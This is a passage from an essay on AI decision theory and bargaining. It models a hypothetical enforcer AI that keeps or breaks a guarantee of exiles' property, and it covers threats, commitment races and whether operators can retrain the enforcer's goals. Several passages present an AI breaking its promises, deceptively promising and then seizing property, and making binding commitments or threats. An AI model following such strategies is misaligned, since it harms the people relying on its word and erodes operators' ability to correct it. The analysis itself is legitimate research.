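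Microsoft wrote these documents about its own models, but an enforcer built to the same aim would give up the exiles' property if its operators insisted. The aim would also let operators stop a closed-minded enforcer from keeping a disastrous promise, or correct one whose prior made it see attackers everywhere. The exiles would benefit from that correction, but operators could use the same power to take their property.

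Retraining also raises a question that Macé and colleagues leave open: whether an agent should be open-minded about its values as well as its beliefs. Suppose that in year 5 the operators teach the enforcer to count any independent settlement as a loss of 150. If it judges its original promise by the new goal, letting the exiles leave with their property was worth 100 − 150 = −50, so it should never have promised, and it seizes the property. If it judges the promise by the goal it had at the time, it keeps the promise, but then the operators have failed to change what it does.

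## How much of the exiles' property the policy protects

The exiles can lose most of what they own even if the enforcer has a sensible prior and nobody tampers with its goals. The discussion so far has covered only two policies, keeping the guarantee and seizing everything, but an updateless enforcer could also take part of the property.

### Taking all but 31 units

Let the exiles own 100 units of property, each worth 1 to them and 0.1 to the enforcer. They get 30 by resisting, so they leave if they expect to keep more than 30 units. An enforcer that lets them keep k units gets

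100 + 0.1 × (100 − k) = 110 − 0.1k.

If the exiles predict perfectly, the enforcer does best by choosing the smallest k for which they will still go, which is 31 units. This earns the enforcer 106.9, compared with 100 for keeping its word in full, so it gains 6.9 while the exiles lose 69 units.

The enforcer is applying its theory correctly, but the best policy according to its prior lets the exiles keep only enough property to make them prefer leaving to staying and fighting. They would keep 61 units if resisting were worth 60 to them, but only 6 if it were worth 5, so the people least able to resist would keep the least.

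Some doubt about the forecast helps the exiles slightly. If they think there is a one-in-ten chance that they have misread the enforcer and will lose everything, they leave only if 90% of what they would otherwise keep is more than 30 units. The enforcer therefore has to let them keep 34 units.

### Exiles who refuse a partial guarantee

The exiles could decide to resist any enforcer that they expect to break its word at all. A policy of taking even one unit would then earn the enforcer nothing, so the enforcer would do best to honour the guarantee in full. The exiles would gain 69 units from this decision if the enforcer believed they would resist.

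The enforcer has some reason not to believe exiles who threaten to resist. If they foresee that they will keep 31 units by leaving and 30 by resisting, then under CDT or EDT they should leave, whatever they said beforehand. This puts them in the enforcer's position in the original game, because they want others to expect something that they will have no reason to do when the time comes. Exiles who choose whole policies could sincerely refuse to leave, provided the enforcer can tell that they reason this way.

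Ordinary stubbornness might be enough. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* compares how American students and Kenyan farmers played it. Nobody in either group accepted an offer of zero, and almost half of the farmers rejected offers of 30 per cent. Those farmers gave up the whole 30 per cent, whereas the exiles would give up only 1 unit out of 31. But the farmers were responding to an actual offer. The exiles would be acting on a forecast of what the enforcer will do later, and they would have to stay united through a conflict.

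A flat refusal has another drawback. *Ultimatum game* considers two players whose ideas of a fair share differ slightly, say $5 and $4.99. If it were rational to reject every offer below one's own figure, this one-cent difference would leave both players with nothing. But a player who accepts every low offer encourages others to make more of them.

Yudkowsky suggests accepting unfair offers only some of the time. If someone demands $6 out of $10 and you think $5 is fair, you agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns just under $5 on average, so the other player would have done better to ask for $5. His general principle, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have under the fair one.

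If the exiles think the guarantee, as worded, is the fair bargain, they should refuse just often enough to bring the enforcer's average below 100.

| Units the exiles would keep | Enforcer's payoff if they leave | How often they refuse | Enforcer's average | Exiles' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 106.9 | 6.5% | 99.95 | 30.9 |
| 60 | 104 | 4% | 99.84 | 58.8 |
| 90 | 101 | 1% | 99.99 | 89.4 |

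An enforcer that foresees these refusals does best by keeping its word. The exiles lose very little under the policy, but only because the enforcer has so little use for their property. If each unit were worth 10 to the enforcer instead of 0.1, letting them keep only 31 units would earn it 790. That would be a bad policy for the enforcer only if the exiles refused more than 87 per cent of the time, and an enforcer might reasonably doubt that they would.

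### Warnings and threats

Exiles who refuse 31 units in order to get 100 are using the harm they can do as leverage. An enforcer that follows FDT responds to only some kinds of leverage, so the exiles need to know whether it would respond to theirs.

Parfit (1984) distinguishes warnings from threats. When someone says they will do something unless you give way, the statement is a warning if doing it would be worse for you but not for them, and a threat if it would be worse for both of you. Exiles who expect to lose everything and say they will resist are giving a warning, because they get 30 by resisting and 0 by leaving.

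Now imagine a different group, the saboteurs, who will leave in any case because they find life under the ruler unbearable. They threaten to wreck the enforcer's power grid on their way out unless it guarantees their property. The enforcer would lose 200 and the saboteurs 5, and they would do it only to make the threat work. They make the threat only if they predict that the enforcer will give in. If they predict correctly, an enforcer whose policy is to give in receives the threat, leaves their property alone and gets 100, while one whose policy is to refuse is never threatened, seizes the property and gets 110. Refusing remains the better policy as long as the chance that the saboteurs mistakenly threaten an enforcer with that policy is less than one in twenty.

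Yudkowsky and Soares count this resistance as an advantage of FDT, since agents who follow it avoid giving others an incentive to extort them. The blackmailer in their example can extract money from CDT and EDT agents, even though both would have paid beforehand for a way to commit to refusing.

Soares and Fallenstein make the same point with counterfactual blackmail, which simplifies their virus case by giving the AI no chance to rewrite itself. A CDT agent pays once the virus is out, so the researcher releases it. The virus would hurt the researcher as much as the AI, so the researcher doesn't release it if the AI would refuse to pay.

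Refusing to bargain doesn't work against the original exiles, because they would fight even if they were certain of getting no concession. The saboteurs would leave quietly if they were certain the enforcer wouldn't give way.

### A guarantee given under threat

Instead of openly refusing the saboteurs' demands, the enforcer can promise whatever they ask, wait until they have crossed the border and left the grid intact, and then seize their property. Saboteurs who foresee this have no reason to threaten the enforcer. If they don't foresee it, the enforcer still gets 110, whereas an open refusal might have led them to sabotage the grid. The enforcer therefore breaks its promise to saboteurs based on the same comparison of policies that leads it to keep its promise to people who would otherwise resist.

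Parfit thought that if we could all read each other's dispositions, it would probably be best for each of us to become a "trustworthy threat-ignorer", who keeps promises and never gives in to threats. But he denied that this made it rational to act that way. In his example, one of two people on an island has enslaved the other by repeatedly threatening to blow the island up. The slave becomes someone who ignores threats, which should end the slavery. But the master forgets about the change and makes the usual threat to get a coconut. The slave refuses, and both die. Parfit concluded that it was rational to acquire the disposition but not to refuse, and he took the same view of keeping a promise when breaking it would be better for oneself.

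For the exiles, the more pressing problem is that the enforcer decides whether they were resisters or saboteurs. That depends on what they would have done if they had expected no concession, which nobody observed. Real groups may also be mixed. Some leaders of a group that would have resisted even without hope of a concession may have talked about burning the harvest, and the enforcer gains 10 by concluding that the talk was extortion.

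The exiles' foresight limits this abuse only loosely. If they would keep everything unless the enforcer classed them as extortionists, they will leave as long as they think the chance of that is below 70 per cent. An enforcer that classed them as extortionists 69 per cent of the time would average 0.31 × 100 + 0.69 × 110 = 106.9, the same as it gets by letting them keep 31 units. It could therefore take just as much by choosing a convenient definition of extortion. The guarantee could define extortion in advance, but the enforcer would still apply the definition.

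The exiles' refusal of a partial guarantee is itself a threat by Parfit's definition, because resisting gives them 30 units when they could have had 31. The exiles can answer that the enforcer promised them 100 units and is threatening to take 69. Which side is the extortionist depends on which division of the property you start from, and each side wants to settle that before the other does.

### Racing to fix a demand

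*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this can go wrong among agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care whether somebody's past malice created their present options. Such agents make threats they expect to work and yield to credible ones, so each wants to commit before the other does. Kokotajlo compares this to the game of Chicken, in which the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but both crash if they do it at once.

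The bargain over the exiles' property has the same structure. The table gives the enforcer's payoff first.

| | Exiles will accept anything above 30 | Exiles will accept only the full 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer will honour the guarantee in full | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| Enforcer will let them keep only 31 | 106.9, 31 | 0, 30 |

If the enforcer fixes its demand first and the exiles learn of it, the exiles do best to leave with 31 units. If the exiles fix their demand first, the enforcer does best to honour the guarantee in full. But if each side commits before learning what the other has done, they can end up in the bottom right-hand corner, in a conflict that both could have avoided.

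With these numbers, the exiles have more reason to be stubborn. Suppose the enforcer will let them keep only 31 units unless it sees that they have committed themselves to refusing. The exiles gain by insisting on the full 100 if there is more than a 1-in-70 chance that the enforcer will see their commitment and yield. The enforcer gains by fixing its own demand only if it thinks there is less than about a 6.5 per cent chance that the exiles have already fixed theirs. If each unit were worth 10 to the enforcer, however, it would fix its demand even if it thought that chance was as high as 87 per cent.

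For Kokotajlo, who commits first depends on what each side has learned about the other when it commits, not on the time by the clock. An enforcer that simulates the exiles, finds that they will refuse its demands, and then gives way has in effect moved second, even if the exiles haven't been born yet. The enforcer therefore has a reason to commit before thinking too hard about them, but that is also when it is most likely to make a mistake. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so an enforcer that does so too soon may commit itself to many bad demands.

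The exiles can't protect their property by refusing to find out what the enforcer has decided. That tactic works in Chicken, where a driver gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel if the other driver is blindfolded. But if the exiles leave without any idea of what the enforcer will do, its policy has no effect on their departure, so it takes everything.

Even parties that mean to be fair can end up fighting if they define fairness differently. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies severely. One thinks that asking for more than the Nash bargaining solution is bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

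The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both standard ways of defining a fair division, and they give different answers in the exile game too. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains compared with having no agreement. It lets the exiles keep all 100 units, because the enforcer then gains 100 and the exiles gain 70, for the highest available product of 7,000. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained, which is 107 for the enforcer and 70 for the exiles. The exiles then keep about 96 units, and each side gets roughly 94 per cent of its maximum gain.

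If the exiles insist on the Nash division and the enforcer insists on the other division, they will fight over 4 units, which are worth 0.4 to the enforcer. Yudkowsky's rule would make this far less dangerous, because the exiles would need to refuse only about one time in 250 to remove the enforcer's gain.

People seldom fight to the death over such things, but Kokotajlo argues that AI systems might, because an AI can make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, may be harder to retaliate against, and may be less restrained by concern for its reputation. People also make brutal threats where no government can stop them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it can help parties cooperate when they don't trust each other, but also enables extortion and brinkmanship. Whatever lets the enforcer convince the exiles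 that it will keep its word could also let it convince them that it will never let them keep more than 31 units.

A dominant power may have less need for such tactics, and Kokotajlo accepts that bargaining might not matter much if one AI became far stronger than everyone else. The exiles have leverage only because their peaceful departure is worth 100 to the enforcer, and they would have none if the enforcer could remove them without loss to itself.

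### Whether very capable agents would avoid the race

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to someone who appears committed. He expects sufficiently intelligent agents to bargain in a way that never rewards an opponent for trying to outmanoeuvre them, so neither side would have a reason to race. For example, if the exiles accept a demand for 31 units only 93.5 per cent of the time, the enforcer can't raise its average payoff, however early it commits to that demand.

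Soto accepts that a superintelligence could follow such a policy but sees no good reason to expect that most would. The policy gives the other side an incentive to be fair, so it works only if the other side responds to incentives. But the other side can use the same tactic. An enforcer that thinks 96 units is fair could check what the exiles consider fair and punish them according to how far their answer is from its own. If the exiles responded to the incentive, they would lower their demand to 96. Each side then waits for the other to adjust, and which one does depends on what they believed at the start. A young AI that thinks most others will simulate it and give way has a reason to be stubborn.

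Yudkowsky is confident partly because these agents would be so capable. Soto doubts that this helps, because the task gets harder as the agents improve. A better Go program will beat a human more easily, but it won't beat a copy of itself any more easily. Similarly, more intelligent bargainers can find better ways to cooperate and better ways to get a little more than their share. Soto thinks it is less likely than not that most superintelligences will easily reach efficient agreements without falling into commitment races.

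The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, said he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he couldn't resolve, and said he had only been describing what a solution would have to look like. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed a simple solution, in which each agent avoids modelling the other until it has committed itself. Within days, an update to the post reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but maintained that the method might stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

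The exile game is also less symmetrical than the meetings these writers imagine, because one side is human. Yudkowsky's rule protects the exiles only if they would really refuse 6.5 per cent of the time and the enforcer can tell that they would. An enforcer that models them well may find that they would complain but leave anyway, in which case it can safely let them keep 31 units.

Some researchers are trying to make clashes less destructive instead of preventing them. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing catastrophic conflict between powerful AIs, studies "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how parties bargain that leave everyone better off whatever strategies they started with. For instance, the enforcer and the exiles might agree that both will spare the grain stores if their demands prove incompatible. Conflict would then leave the enforcer with 5 units instead of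 0 and the exiles with 30.5 instead of 30. The two sides would not have to agree on what is fair, and the exiles would still leave for 31 units. But each side would have to trust the other not to demand more because fighting had become less destructive.

Such an agreement also has to come before either side makes a commitment that rules it out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the group has begun testing whether current AI models are willing to make commitments of that kind, though a staff shortage is holding the work back.
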